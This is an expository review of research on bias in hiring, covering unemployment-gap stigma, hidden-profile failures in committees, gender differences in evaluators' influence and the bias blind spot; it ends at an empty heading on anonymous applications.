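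For *Nonemployment stigma as rational herding* (2008), Oberholzer-Gee sent 628 applications to Swiss employers and found that the long-term unemployed were less likely to hear back. He also surveyed 766 employers by telephone. Nüß's *Duration Dependence as an Unemployment Stigma* (2017) summarises the survey as evidence that employers both drew their own conclusions about unemployed applicants' productivity and followed other employers.

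In a much larger experiment, Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2012, *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*) sent about 12,000 résumés to some 3,000 job advertisements in the 100 largest American metropolitan areas. The callback rate fell from roughly 7% after one month without work to 4% after eight, then levelled off. This levelling off is consistent with herding, because once employers reject people for the gap itself, further months without work provide little new information about what anyone thought of the applicant.

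Kroft and colleagues also used the differences between cities to compare three explanations:

- If employers treat a gap as a sign of hidden weaknesses, it should hurt applicants more in tight labour markets, where it is more informative.
- If employers simply rank applicants and call those with the shortest gaps, it should hurt them more where jobs are scarce, because they have more competitors.
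- If employers think skills fade at a steady rate, the state of the market should make no difference.

They found that gaps hurt applicants more in tight markets, which supports the first explanation, though they do not rule out some role for the other two. The pattern differs for ethnic minorities in Western Europe, whose callback ratio was lower when unemployment was high. Nüß reports that labour market tightness also helped explain the penalty in Germany, where callbacks for young men with vocational training fell by 26–35% at ten months. Sacchi and Samuel (2024) list only five field experiments on the subject, so the evidence is limited.

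Other experiments found a smaller penalty for unemployment gaps, or none. For *Do Employers Use Unemployment as a Sorting Criterion When Hiring?* (2014), Eriksson and Rooth sent 8,466 applications to 3,786 Swedish employers in 2007. Chicago Policy Review's *Do Employers Care About Potential Employees' Long-term Unemployment Spells?* (2014) reports that gaps of up to six months made no difference. At nine months, callbacks fell by about 20% in low- and mid-skill jobs but not in high-skill jobs. Farber and colleagues found no link between gaps and callbacks for experienced women with degrees who applied for office jobs in eight American cities.

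Education may explain part of the disagreement, since Farber and colleagues, like Eriksson and Rooth, found no penalty where applicants had or needed a degree. Employers also have more evidence about experienced applicants than the latest gap, which should weaken any inference from the gap. However, the experiments also differed in country, year and applicants' ages, so nobody has shown which of these differences matters.

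### Rejection, lost skills or low motivation

An employer who avoids the long-term unemployed may think that others have already rejected them, that their skills have faded or that they were never very motivated. Di Stasio, Caers and colleagues (2018), in *Why Are Employers Put Off by Long Spells of Unemployment?*, tried to measure how much each belief matters. They asked 219 people in Flanders who regularly took part in hiring to judge five invented applicants each for a job as a counter assistant. The researchers randomly assigned each applicant between one and 36 months of unemployment. Participants rated how likely they were to invite each applicant to an interview, then how much they agreed with statements about the applicant's motivation, abilities, skills and past rejections.

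Each extra month without work lowered the interview rating by 0.062 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much of this effect each of the participants' beliefs explained.

| Belief about the applicant | Share of the effect |
|---|---|
| Lacks fixed qualities, mainly motivation | 38.7% |
| Other employers have often rejected the applicant | about 8% |
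| Would be hard to train | about 6% |
| Has lost skills | not statistically significant |
| Not explained by any of these | 41.9% |

The true share for herding could be well above the estimated 8%, because the model counts a belief about rejections only if it affects the interview rating separately from the other beliefs. If a recruiter reasons that many employers have turned an applicant down and that he must therefore be unmotivated, the recruiter is following those employers, but the model attributes the effect to motivation. Longer gaps did make participants much more likely to think that others had rejected the applicant. The true share could also be below 8%, because the researchers randomised only the gaps, and participants who were already unenthusiastic about an applicant may have agreed with any unfavourable statement. Di Stasio and colleagues suggest a better test, an experiment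 in which researchers tell recruiters how many employers have rejected each applicant.

Lost skills are a weaker explanation. In Oberholzer-Gee's telephone survey and an earlier British one, some employers thought unemployed people's skills had deteriorated, but the British employers gave low motivation as the most important reason. *The Stigma of Unemployment* reports two studies in which people judged the unemployed less favourably as soon as they were out of work, before any skill could have faded, but Eriksson and Rooth found no such immediate penalty among real employers. The counter assistant's job also requires mostly general skills, so recruiters might worry more about lost skills in a programmer or a surgeon who had not worked for two years.

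Eriksson and Rooth also found that employers ignored long periods of unemployment in the past if the applicant had worked since. Herding can explain this, because the later job shows that another employer hired the applicant. The other two beliefs can also explain it, since a year of steady work is evidence of motivation and a chance to recover lost skills. But none of the three easily explains a result from Farber and colleagues, who gave some of their applicants a low-level temporary job, for example in a shop, after they had lost an office job. Such a job shows that someone was willing to hire the applicant and that she was willing to work, yet it reduced her chance of a callback. Farber and colleagues suggest that employers may take the job as a sign that she is unsuited to office work, or that staff may mechanically reject anyone whose most recent job doesn't match the vacancy.

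## How hiring committees combine their members' views

A committee can judge candidates better than its members would alone, because their mistakes partly cancel out and each member knows something the others don't. The committee loses some of this advantage when members vote in turn and follow the first few votes. It can also lose the advantage even when every member has independently formed an honest opinion.

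### How much another evaluator adds

Suppose each evaluator's score misses a candidate's true ability by a typical 10 points. If a committee averages n scores, the variance of its error is:

error variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Here σ² is the variance of one evaluator's error (10² = 100), and ρ is the correlation between any two evaluators' errors. Each error has a part that all the evaluators share, with variance ρσ², and a part unique to each evaluator, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging reduces only the second part.

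If the evaluators' errors are unrelated, the average of four scores has a typical error of 5 points. If ρ = 0.5, the bracket equals 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 and the typical error is 7.9 points. Dividing 1 by 0.625 gives 1.6, so these four evaluators are together as accurate as 1.6 independent ones. The table gives the equivalent number of independent evaluators for other committees.

| Correlation between errors | Two evaluators | Four evaluators | Eight evaluators | Upper limit |
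|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Two evaluators with unrelated errors are more accurate than a committee of any size whose members' errors correlate at 0.5. Errors correlate when evaluators share a stereotype, read the same flattering reference, hear the same rehearsed answer or discuss the candidate with each other.

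### Facts that only one member knows

Discussion lets members combine the facts behind their conclusions, while averaging combines only the conclusions. This difference matters most when there is a hidden profile, meaning that members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each of them alone knows. Suppose three members of the hospital's committee have read the same two applications, and each has also talked separately to the candidates or their referees. All the facts are equally important.

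| Who knows the facts | Facts in favour of A | Facts in favour of B |
|---|---|---|
| All three members | 1 | 4 |
| Only the head of purchasing | 2 | 0 |
| Only the ward manager | 2 | 0 |
| Only the recruiter | 2 | 0 |
| **Total known to each member** | **3** | **4** |
| **Total known to the committee** | **7** | **4** |

Every member prefers B because each knows four facts in B's favour and only three in A's, although the committee as a whole knows seven in A's favour. The members would vote unanimously for B in a secret ballot, and their average scores would also favour B. They can find out that A is the better candidate only by telling each other what they know.

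Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups find the best candidate. Groups of four students chose between three invented candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points, four neutral ones and four bad ones, while each of the others had four good, eight neutral and four bad. In 18 groups, every member read the full descriptions, and 83% of these groups chose the best candidate. In the other 38 groups, each member read only part of each description, though the group together had all of it. Only 18% of these groups chose the best candidate, even though the researchers had told participants that other members might have different information.

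Discussion tended to strengthen the misleading first impressions. In one version of the experiment, 61% of participants preferred the same inferior candidate before discussion and 75% preferred him afterwards. In another, the facts split each group between two inferior candidates, but this disagreement did not help groups choose the best one either. All seven groups that chose the best candidate had at least two members who favoured him from the start.

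Stasser and Titus suggest that members mention only some of what they know, and that a fact is more likely to come up when everyone knows it. In the hospital example, suppose each member mentions any given fact with probability 0.3. A fact that all three know comes up 66% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one member knows. A member needs to hear at least two of her colleagues' four private facts to have more reasons for A than for B, and the chance of that is about 35%. It rises to 82% if members mention each fact with probability 0.6.

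Later research also suggests that the amount of private information people share matters most. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when all members had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) adds that decision quality correlated at 0.56 with how much of the private information groups pooled, but only at 0.25 with how much the discussion focused on it. *Process gains in group decision making* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2011) likewise concludes that groups fail because they pool too little information, not because they favour shared facts. A committee can therefore spend a lot of time on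 what everyone already knows, as long as members also share what only they know.

Separate interviews create the conditions for a hidden profile, because each evaluator may learn different facts about a candidate. In *Information Exchange in Personnel Selection Decisions*, Dose (2003) gave 244 students different facts about three candidates and had them choose one in groups. The groups often shared too little information to identify the best candidate. They also discussed a higher proportion of the negative facts than of the positive ones, which could favour a candidate the committee knows less about.

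These failure rates don't show how often real committees choose badly, because the researchers arranged the facts so that a group would fail if it followed its members' first impressions. When the shared and private facts favor the same candidate, a committee can choose the right person even if its members share very little of what they privately know. The experiments also define the best candidate by the facts available to the group, whereas a real committee may know nothing about what will matter most in the job.

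### Why hearing the facts may not be enough

Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, tested whether people would choose the best job candidate if they had all the facts. Each participant read some facts about the candidates, formed a preference, and then read the record of an invented discussion that contained all the facts. Participants decided alone, so they faced no pressure to please colleagues or reach agreement. Most participants whose initial facts were misleading still failed to choose the best candidate. They rated facts that supported their first preference as better information than facts that contradicted it, which helped explain why they stuck with that preference.

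People may do this without meaning to protect their opinion. They accept a fact that fits what they already believe because it seems unremarkable. They examine a contrary fact more closely, so they are more likely to find something wrong with it. If the ward manager already prefers B, he may accept a vague compliment about B but ask whether A's excellent reference came from a friend.

The record of the discussion might itself have influenced participants by showing colleagues confirming the shared facts. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) replaced this record with plain lists of facts about three applicants for a professorship.

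| How people received the facts | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| One complete list, deciding alone | 87% |
| Three partial lists at once, deciding alone | 78% |
| One misleading list, then a first choice, then the other two lists, deciding alone | 25% |
| One misleading list each, then a first choice, then a discussion in threes | 7% |

The second and third rows use the same lists, so the large difference between them comes from forming a preference too early. We can use the third row to estimate how well groups would do if they shared everything. If a group succeeds whenever at least one of its three members sees the answer, about 42% of groups (0.75³) would still fail. 14 of the 15 groups actually failed, so discussion must have added other problems. The samples were small, and the difference between the third row's 25% success rate and the groups' 7% could be due to chance.

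In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes offer a different explanation, based on memory. They labelled each fact about a candidate as positive, neutral or negative and paid participants more for choosing a better candidate. Groups almost always found the best candidate when members could take their notes into the discussion. Without notes they usually failed, even in a second experiment with fewer facts to remember. Based on how much members remembered, the researchers calculated that a little over 75% of groups in the second experiment should have succeeded, but only 35% did.

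They attribute most of the shortfall to errors that nobody could correct. A colleague will correct the recruiter if she misremembers something in an application that everyone has read, but nobody can if she misremembers what a referee told only her. Committees may therefore spend so long on shared facts partly because they are sorting out contradictions in what members remember.

The two explanations are compatible. Lightle and colleagues fixed the value of every fact in advance, which left participants little room to explain away the ones they disliked. Facts about real candidates have no preset value, so an evaluator with perfect notes can still persuade herself that a fact she dislikes doesn't count.

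Repetition may also distort people's judgement. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018) played people a recording about four applicants for a room in a shared flat. One applicant had six good points and two bad ones, and another had three of each. Without repetition, people rated the first at about 60 out of 100 and the second at 46. When some facts were repeated, so that listeners heard seven favourable statements and three unfavourable ones about the weaker applicant, they rated the weaker applicant at 56 and the stronger one at 55. Warning people to ignore the repetitions did not help, and they rated the weaker applicant at 60. Committee members are most likely to repeat the facts that they all know.

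### Seeing what colleagues think

Knowing colleagues' opinions seems to make it harder to use their facts. Nicholson and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which some participants learned which candidates their supposed colleagues preferred. Only 28% of them solved the hidden profile, compared with 61% of those who learned nothing about preferences. Among face-to-face groups, 7% succeeded when members began by stating their preferences and 40% when they began with the facts. Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, in *Effects of consensus information and task demonstrability on preference-consistent information evaluation*, found that members of a majority were especially inclined to rate new facts by whether those facts supported the preference they already held.

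There is very little direct evidence from real hiring on how seeing earlier scores affects evaluators. The most specific figures come from Greenhouse, which sells recruitment software with a setting that hides colleagues' scores until an interviewer has submitted their own. Greenhouse's *How interview scorecard peeking can create bias in hiring* (2026) analyses scores from more than 10 million interviews that two or more people conducted together. Interviewers who had looked at a colleague's score were 3.6% more likely to give an identical rating.

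This comparison doesn't prove that looking changed anyone's mind, because interviewers who look may differ from those who don't. For example, they may work in teams that talk more between interviews. On the other hand, the measure doesn't count interviewers who move closer to a colleague's score without matching it. The company also doesn't make clear whether 3.6% is a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. Its estimate of 36,000 biased ratings per million interviews would be correct only for percentage points. If the increase is relative and interviewers who hadn't looked agreed half the time, the number would be 18,000.

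### Whose recommendation prevails

Evaluators can submit their scores independently and still have unequal influence when they meet. Radbruch and Schiprowski (2023), in *Committee Deliberation and Gender Differences in Influence*, studied this at a large consulting company in the German-speaking countries. The records cover 8,117 interviews with 2,913 candidates for graduate jobs and internships between 2017 and 2021. Three evaluators, or two towards the end of the period, interviewed each candidate separately. Each recorded a recommendation to reject the candidate, possibly make an offer, or make an offer. The evaluators then met to decide, with no voting rule.

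About half of the candidates had so little support that they almost never got an offer, and about 15% had so much that they nearly always did. The remaining 35% were open to debate, and the discussion mattered a great deal for them. In these cases, a clear recommendation to hire led to an offer 56% of the time, but so did 45% of recommendations to reject.

The researchers measured influence by whether the committee's decision matched an evaluator's original recommendation. Decisions matched men's recommendations about 70% of the time and women's about 65%, a gap of 4.9 percentage points. The gap was still 4.2 points after the researchers accounted for experience, generosity in scoring, disagreement with colleagues and other differences. An evaluator would gain about that much influence from three more years of interviewing. The gap was about 8 points where there was room for debate, and 11.5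 points when an evaluator disagreed as strongly as possible with both colleagues.

The gap was concentrated among candidates interviewed by two men and one woman, the most common combination. Among them it was 5.6 points overall and 9.2 points where there was room for debate. When two women and one man had interviewed the candidate, the researchers found no gap in either direction, so being outnumbered doesn't explain the result by itself.

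The study found no sign that women's recommendations were less accurate than men's, a difference that might have justified giving them less weight. Women had as much interviewing experience as men and were as likely to be managers. Their recommendations were also as closely related to candidates' school grades and CV scores as men's were. The data don't include later job performance, so this check is only partial, and it is unclear whether the unequal influence led the company to hire worse people.

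The data cannot show which behaviour in the discussion causes the gap, because nobody recorded what the evaluators said. Women may defend their opinions less often, or men may be less willing to change theirs after hearing a colleague's evidence. Laboratory studies offer some support for both. A company would need to know the cause to close the gap, since encouraging women to speak up would achieve little if men were unwilling to change their opinions.

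The gap also matters for female candidates, who were 17% less likely than men to be hired after reaching the interview stage. Male evaluators were 11–12 percentage points less likely to give a woman a favourable recommendation than a man. Among female evaluators, the difference was about half as large. The company assigned candidates of each sex to evaluators roughly at random, so male and female evaluators saw similar candidates. At least one group of evaluators must have misjudged how male and female candidates compared, though the data are not enough to tell which.

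When three men had interviewed the candidates, 39% of the male candidates received offers, and the rate for female candidates was about 10 points lower. Replacing one of the men with a woman did not narrow the gap. A lone woman makes only one of the three recommendations, and the committee is less likely to follow it, but the researchers could not separate these two effects. The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Does the gender composition of scientific committees matter* describes research in another setting, where male evaluators became less favourable to female candidates when women sat on the committee with them.

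Discussion may also add bias that was not in the individual scores. In laboratory experiments reported in *Gender Bias in Opinion Aggregation* (2021), people rated how well others had performed a task, and gender bias increased when the raters could deliberate.

When candidates had two female interviewers and one male interviewer, the consulting company's gap in offers between men and women closed or slightly reversed. Male candidates received fewer offers than with other combinations of interviewers, and female candidates received more. These comparisons are less certain than the gap in influence, because just 111 female candidates had only male interviewers and just 199 male candidates had two female interviewers.

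## Why people do not see their own bias

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see oneself as less biased than other people. When the hospital's ward manager and recruiter disagree about whom to hire, for example, each may think the other fell for a candidate's charm. An evaluator who trusts her own judgement has little reason to check it or to accept a hiring procedure that limits it.

### How people rate themselves and others

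In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked 24 Stanford psychology students to read descriptions of eight biases, which were called "effects" or "tendencies" in the questionnaire. The students rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they and the average American showed each one. On average, they rated themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75.

Stanford students might really be less biased than the average American, so the following year 30 students compared themselves with their classmates instead. The gap shrank but did not disappear (5.05 against 5.85). These students also rated three failings that people tend to notice in themselves, at the time or soon afterwards: procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. They rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these, though the difference could be due to chance. A survey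 of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport produced a similar pattern.

Learning about a bias did not make most people admit to it. In another study, 91 students rated themselves on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 of them came out better than the average Stanford student. They then read that 70–80% of people rate themselves this way, and said how objective measures would rate them. Only 24% of the 79 admitted their ratings were too flattering, while 63% thought them accurate and 13% too modest.

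In the last study, 20 pairs of students took a bogus test of "social intelligence". The researchers randomly gave one member of each pair a high score and the other a low one. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid than their partner did. Students in these pairs said that the score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test more than their own (4.30 against 3.57 out of 7). The difference came mostly from the high scorers, who saw much bias in their partners' complaints. A manager who got his own job through an interview is in a similar position when a rejected candidate complains that the interview was unfair.

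Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated the comparison with 969 people in the United States and Hong Kong. Participants rated themselves less prone to biases than others by 1.00 standard deviations, a slightly larger gap than in the original surveys. They also rated themselves less prone to procrastination and the other noticeable failings, by 0.34 standard deviations. The original surveys were probably too small to detect this second gap. Noticing a failing therefore seems to make people more modest about it, but they still rate themselves better than others.

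Some people have a larger blind spot than others. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, developed a 14-question scale to measure the difference. A person's score is how biased she rates the average American minus how biased she rates herself, averaged over 14 biases. When 83 people retook the test eight days later, their two scores correlated at 0.80, so the scale measures something fairly stable. Among 661 people who took it in a later study, about 85% rated themselves as clearly less biased than the average American, and only one person rated herself as clearly more biased.

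Three of the 14 biases are especially relevant to hiring. The table gives average ratings out of 7 from Scopelliti's first study and from *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022), which used the same questions but asked about "the average survey respondent" instead of the average American.

| | Others (Scopelliti and colleagues) | Self (Scopelliti and colleagues) | Others (Mandel and colleagues) | Self (Mandel and colleagues) |
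|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon effect | 5.73 | 3.60 | 4.80 | 4.08 |
| Halo effect of good looks | 5.89 | 4.16 | 4.78 | 4.60 |
| Gender stereotyping | 5.46 | 3.62 | 4.60 | 3.83 |

Both groups of participants thought that other people were more biased than they were in all three ways, but the gaps were less than half as large in the second study as in the first. This may be because people think worse of the average American than of someone filling in the same questionnaire, though the samples also differed.

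### What the ratings prove

Most members of a group can be less biased than the group's arithmetic mean. If nine people have a bias of 2 and a tenth has a bias of 12, the mean is 3, and nine of the ten are below it. So researchers are not quite right to infer a blind spot, as they usually do, from the claim that most people cannot be less biased than their peers. But if everyone's ratings were accurate, the group's average self-rating would equal the rating its members give the average member. Students in Pronin's study gave themselves 5.05 and one another 5.85, so some of those ratings must be wrong. The figures don't show whether the students thought too well of themselves or too badly of their classmates.

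They also do not show which students were wrong. Of the 79 students who rated themselves better than average, 60 stood by their ratings after reading about the effect. Pronin and colleagues point out that no more than about 46 of the 91 students could have been in the better half. At least 14 of the 60 were therefore mistaken, but the other 46 may have been right, in which case they were not denying a bias.

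A blind spot score also does not directly measure how biased a person's decisions are. Suppose we could measure the actual bias of three members of the hospital's committee on the same scale they use to rate themselves.

| | Rating of own bias | Rating of average member's bias | Blind spot score | Actual bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Head of purchasing | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
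| Finance director | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The recruiter and the head of purchasing have the same score, although she is right about her own bias and he is badly wrong about his. The finance director is the most biased of the three but scores zero, because he knows how biased he is and thinks the others are just as biased.

Blind-spot scores predict biased conduct poorly. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich compared people's blind spots with their performance on tasks that reveal bias and, according to Mandel and colleagues, found the two generally unrelated. People who did better on measures of intelligence and reflective thinking had slightly larger blind spots, but not because they were less biased.

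Mandel and colleagues tested this again in two experiments with 1,057 people. Cognitive ability correlated with the blind spot at 0.20 in both, so it accounted for about 4% of the variation in the blind spot between people. People with higher cognitive ability rated themselves as less biased in the first experiment and rated others as more biased in the second. The second experiment also measured six actual biases. The blind spot was related to only one of them, the halo effect, and people with a larger blind spot showed less of it. Scopelliti and colleagues found almost no link between the blind spot and participants' SAT scores. Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from the blind spot, but the evidence that it makes the blind spot worse is weak.

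To show that people misjudge their own bias, researchers need to measure how much something biased them and ask them about its influence in the same experiment. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports such an experiment, in which people worked with an accurate algorithm and a biased one. They said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the biased one had increased their bias as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy.

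Carnegie Mellon University reports that in Scopelliti's later studies, high scorers were the most likely to ignore advice and the least likely to learn from training to reduce bias. On a hiring committee, such a person might be less likely to follow the majority, but also less willing to change her mind when a colleague has a good reason.

### Judging oneself by thoughts and others by actions

The leading explanation is that people look for different evidence of bias in themselves and in others. An interviewer who wonders whether a candidate's age affected the score she gave searches her memory for a thought about age. If she finds none, she concludes that age had no effect. Her colleague doesn't have access to her thoughts, so he looks at her scores and sees that she gave the three oldest candidates the lowest ones.

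Pronin and Matthew Kugler tested this in 2007, in experiments that Pronin describes in a chapter of *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology*, edited by Zanna (2009). They gave participants low scores on the bogus test of social intelligence and asked them to think aloud about whether the test was valid. Observers then judged how much the low score had biased each participant's opinion of the test. They saw more bias in participants who had criticised the test more harshly (a correlation of 0.48), but participants' judgements of their own bias had no significant relation to how harsh they had been.

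Half of the observers also heard a recording of the test-taker's thoughts, which seldom contained any sign of bias. These observers saw as much bias as the others did, although most people who heard such recordings considered them genuine. So the difference arises partly because people give others' thoughts less weight than their own, even when they can hear them. An interviewer who tells the committee "I never even thought about her age" may be sincere, but her statement is more convincing to her than to anyone else.

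People may notice a bias when it affects their feelings. In another experiment from the chapter, students at a selective American university read about a plan to deduct 20% from the admission scores of applicants from the northeastern United States. Students from that region who felt annoyed by the plan took their annoyance as a sign that they were biased. The experimenter told some participants that the questionnaire's purple paper had been irritating people. Northeastern students who heard this rated themselves as less biased, apparently because they blamed the paper for their annoyance.

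Pronin and Kugler also had some students read an article about how little introspection reveals. These students then rated themselves as no less biased than their classmates, while students who had read an unrelated article still rated themselves as less biased. This supports the explanation, but the experiment measured only what the students said about themselves, not whether their judgement improved.

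A replication of another part of the work had mixed results. In the original research, people said they relied more on introspection when judging themselves and more on how people generally behave when judging others. In the replication by Mandel and colleagues, people said they relied more on general behaviour than on introspection in both cases, though by a smaller margin when judging themselves. The tendency to use introspection more for oneself correlated only weakly with the blind spot (0.11). However, these figures depend on people's reports of how they reached a judgement, which are a product of introspection. The experiment with the observers is better evidence because it compares people's judgements of bias with what the test-takers did.

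Adam Hahn and colleagues found in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2014) that people have some awareness of the biases employers often call "unconscious". This complicates Pronin's explanation, which assumes that biases mostly work outside awareness. Before taking the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair social groups with good and bad words, participants predicted their own results for five groups. Their predictions were surprisingly accurate and seemed to reflect knowledge of themselves in particular, not just of how people in general would respond. Yet the attitudes people openly state usually match their test results poorly.

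An evaluator may know, if asked in the right way, that she reacts more warmly to some groups than to others, but she may not be able to tell when this reaction has raised a particular candidate's score. The blind spot may have less to do with the reaction than with its effect on decisions, and an evaluator who says she had no idea she felt this way may be partly wrong.

### Disagreement, self-flattery and the wording of the question

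Pronin, in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, names two possible causes besides introspection: people believe they see things as they are, and they like to think well of themselves.

If the ward manager believes he sees a candidate as she really is, he needs to explain why the recruiter sees her differently. The recruiter could know something he doesn't, but he may find it easier to assume that the recruiter is biased. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross argue in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* that people see others as more biased than themselves partly because others' judgements sometimes differ from their own. The study of 20 pairs fits this account but is a weak test of it, because the two students in each pair always had opposite scores and usually disagreed. The results can't show how much bias the students would have seen in someone who agreed with them.

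Some of the evidence for self-flattery comes from the airport survey, where the worse a bias sounded, the less prone to it travellers thought they were compared with others (a correlation of 0.70). But biases that sound bad also tend to be the ones people don't notice in themselves, so Pronin and colleagues couldn't separate the two causes. They suggest that each reinforces the other, because people who notice a failing try to overcome it, and if they can't, they come to regard it as common and forgivable. Scopelliti and colleagues found that their scale measures something distinct from self-esteem and narcissism, which counts against vanity as the whole explanation. Vanity could still explain why people in the replication claimed to procrastinate less than others, since people usually know when they are procrastinating.

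Mandel and colleagues suggest a more mundane explanation. Participants read that psychologists have found a certain bias in people, then rate how biased the average person is. Cooperative participants will repeat what they have just read, but the description gives them no information about their own bias. If this explanation is right, ratings of others should vary less than ratings of oneself, and more of them should be above the midpoint of the scale. Both predictions held. In the first experiment, 74% of participants gave others an average rating above the midpoint, and 50% gave themselves one.

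Neither prediction is very distinctive, though. Self-ratings should vary more on any theory, because each participant is rating a different person instead of the same average person. If people think others are more biased than they are, for whatever reason, more of their ratings of others will be above the midpoint. Mandel and colleagues did not compare different wordings. Pronin and colleagues had already changed "people" to "some people" in their second and third surveys so that participants would feel less obliged to call their peers biased, and the gap remained. The wording probably inflates the blind spot without creating it.

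Students in the first Stanford survey also rated one of their parents, and considered the parent about as free of bias as themselves. This result is harder to interpret. It fits Mandel's explanation, because a general statement about people gives little information about one's own parent. It would also fit family loyalty, which is Pronin and colleagues' interpretation.

### Evaluators who feel objective

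Professional experience does not seem to remove the blind spot. Thomas and Reimann (2022), in *The bias blind spot among HR employees in hiring decisions*, surveyed 234 human resources employees in Switzerland about seven biases that can affect interviews. The participants rated the average colleague in their field as more susceptible than themselves. Men had a larger blind spot than women on some of the measures, though Scopelliti's 661 respondents showed no such difference. The survey did not measure how biased the participants are when they choose a candidate.

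Feeling objective may itself increase discrimination. In *"I Think It, Therefore It's True"* (2007), Uhlmann and Cohen, who also ran the police chief study, prompted some participants to think of themselves as objective before they judged job applicants. These participants discriminated more by sex, particularly if they endorsed stereotypes or if the researchers had subtly brought stereotypes to mind. Uhlmann and Cohen suggest that people who feel objective treat their own thoughts as valid and worth acting on. An evaluator who thinks a man would suit the job better, for example, would not ask where that thought came from. Similarly, an evaluator who changes the criteria after seeing the candidates may trust the new criteria because they seem right.

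The experiment on age discrimination complicates this account. Answering a questionnaire about their own objectivity again made participants discriminate more, but so did answering one about their own biases. Participants tended to deny the biases, so the second questionnaire may also have left them feeling objective. Psychologists have often failed to replicate the effects of brief prompts like these, so it is risky to assume that an evaluator's passing sense of objectivity has much effect in real hiring.

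An organisation can encourage the same feeling in its managers. In *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations* (2010), Emilio Castilla and Stephen Benard ran three experiments with 445 people with managerial experience, who read employee profiles and recommended bonuses, promotions and dismissals. When the company's core values emphasised merit, participants gave a man a larger bonus than a woman who had performed equally well. One possible reason is that managers who believe their company is fair feel less need to check their own fairness, but the experiments did not establish this. The experiments also concerned rewards for existing employees, who have performance ratings. A statement about merit may not have the same effect on hiring, where evaluators know less.

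### The same decisions under another name

People may see their own bias more easily if they don't recognise the decision as theirs. Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge (2024) tested this in *People see more of their biases in algorithms* by showing people their own judgements and attributing them to an algorithm. The research consisted of nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants (Boston University, *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*).

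In the first experiment, participants said how likely they were to rent various Airbnb listings. Each listing showed a star rating and the name of a host, which was distinctively white or distinctively African American. The researchers then explained how a host's race could affect such judgements. They showed each participant a set of ratings and asked, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely it was that bias had influenced them. Participants saw one of four things:

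- their own ratings, labelled as their own
- their own ratings, labelled as an algorithm's
- their own ratings, labelled as another person's
- the ratings of a real algorithm that had learned from their preferences

Participants saw more bias in ratings they attributed to an algorithm or another person than in ratings they knew to be their own, even when the ratings were identical. Other experiments found the same result for bias based on the race, sex, age and attractiveness of Airbnb hosts or ride-hailing drivers. In Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, Morewedge adds that the result also held for participants in the disadvantaged group, such as women judging the effect of a driver's sex. Participants with the largest blind spots about their own bias were the most likely to see more bias in the algorithm than in themselves.

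This helps narrow down the causes of the blind spot. Disagreement can't be the whole explanation, because the ratings under the other label were the participant's own. The wording of a question about the average person can't be the whole explanation either, since participants were judging a particular set of ratings. Introspection and self-flattery both remain plausible, and Celiktutan and colleagues think both contribute. Participants thought race had influenced the algorithm more than it had influenced them, but saw no such difference for star ratings. Both explanations predict this, because people know when they are looking at star ratings and have no reason to be embarrassed about it.

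Identical ratings contain the same amount of bias whatever their label, so participants who saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings than in their own could have been underestimating their own bias or overestimating the algorithm's. Some participants could earn a cash bonus by matching the judgement of another participant who saw the same ratings, but that participant might have been wrong as well.

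The final experiment provides better evidence that people were missing bias in their own ratings. Participants could correct the ratings they had seen, all of which were their own, but some thought an algorithm had produced them. This group made more corrections, which left their ratings less biased than those of participants who knew the ratings were their own.

An employer could apply this without deceiving anyone by training a simple model on a manager's past scores and asking him to look for bias in its recommendations. But participants in these experiments knew which bias to look for, and they judged holiday rentals and drivers, not job candidates. People are also more likely to object to a bias that conflicts with their own views, according to research cited in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on biased hiring algorithms. A manager who still believes the stereotype behind his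 old scores may therefore see no bias in the model's recommendations.

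## What reduces bias in hiring, and what does not

Employers can try to reduce bias in hiring by hiding information from evaluators, changing how evaluators assess candidates, using a formula for the final comparison, or trying to change the evaluators themselves. People rarely notice their own bias, so remedies that don't require them to notice it have an advantage. But a remedy for one bias often does nothing about another, and anonymous applications have sometimes harmed the applicants they are supposed to help.

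### Anonymous applications

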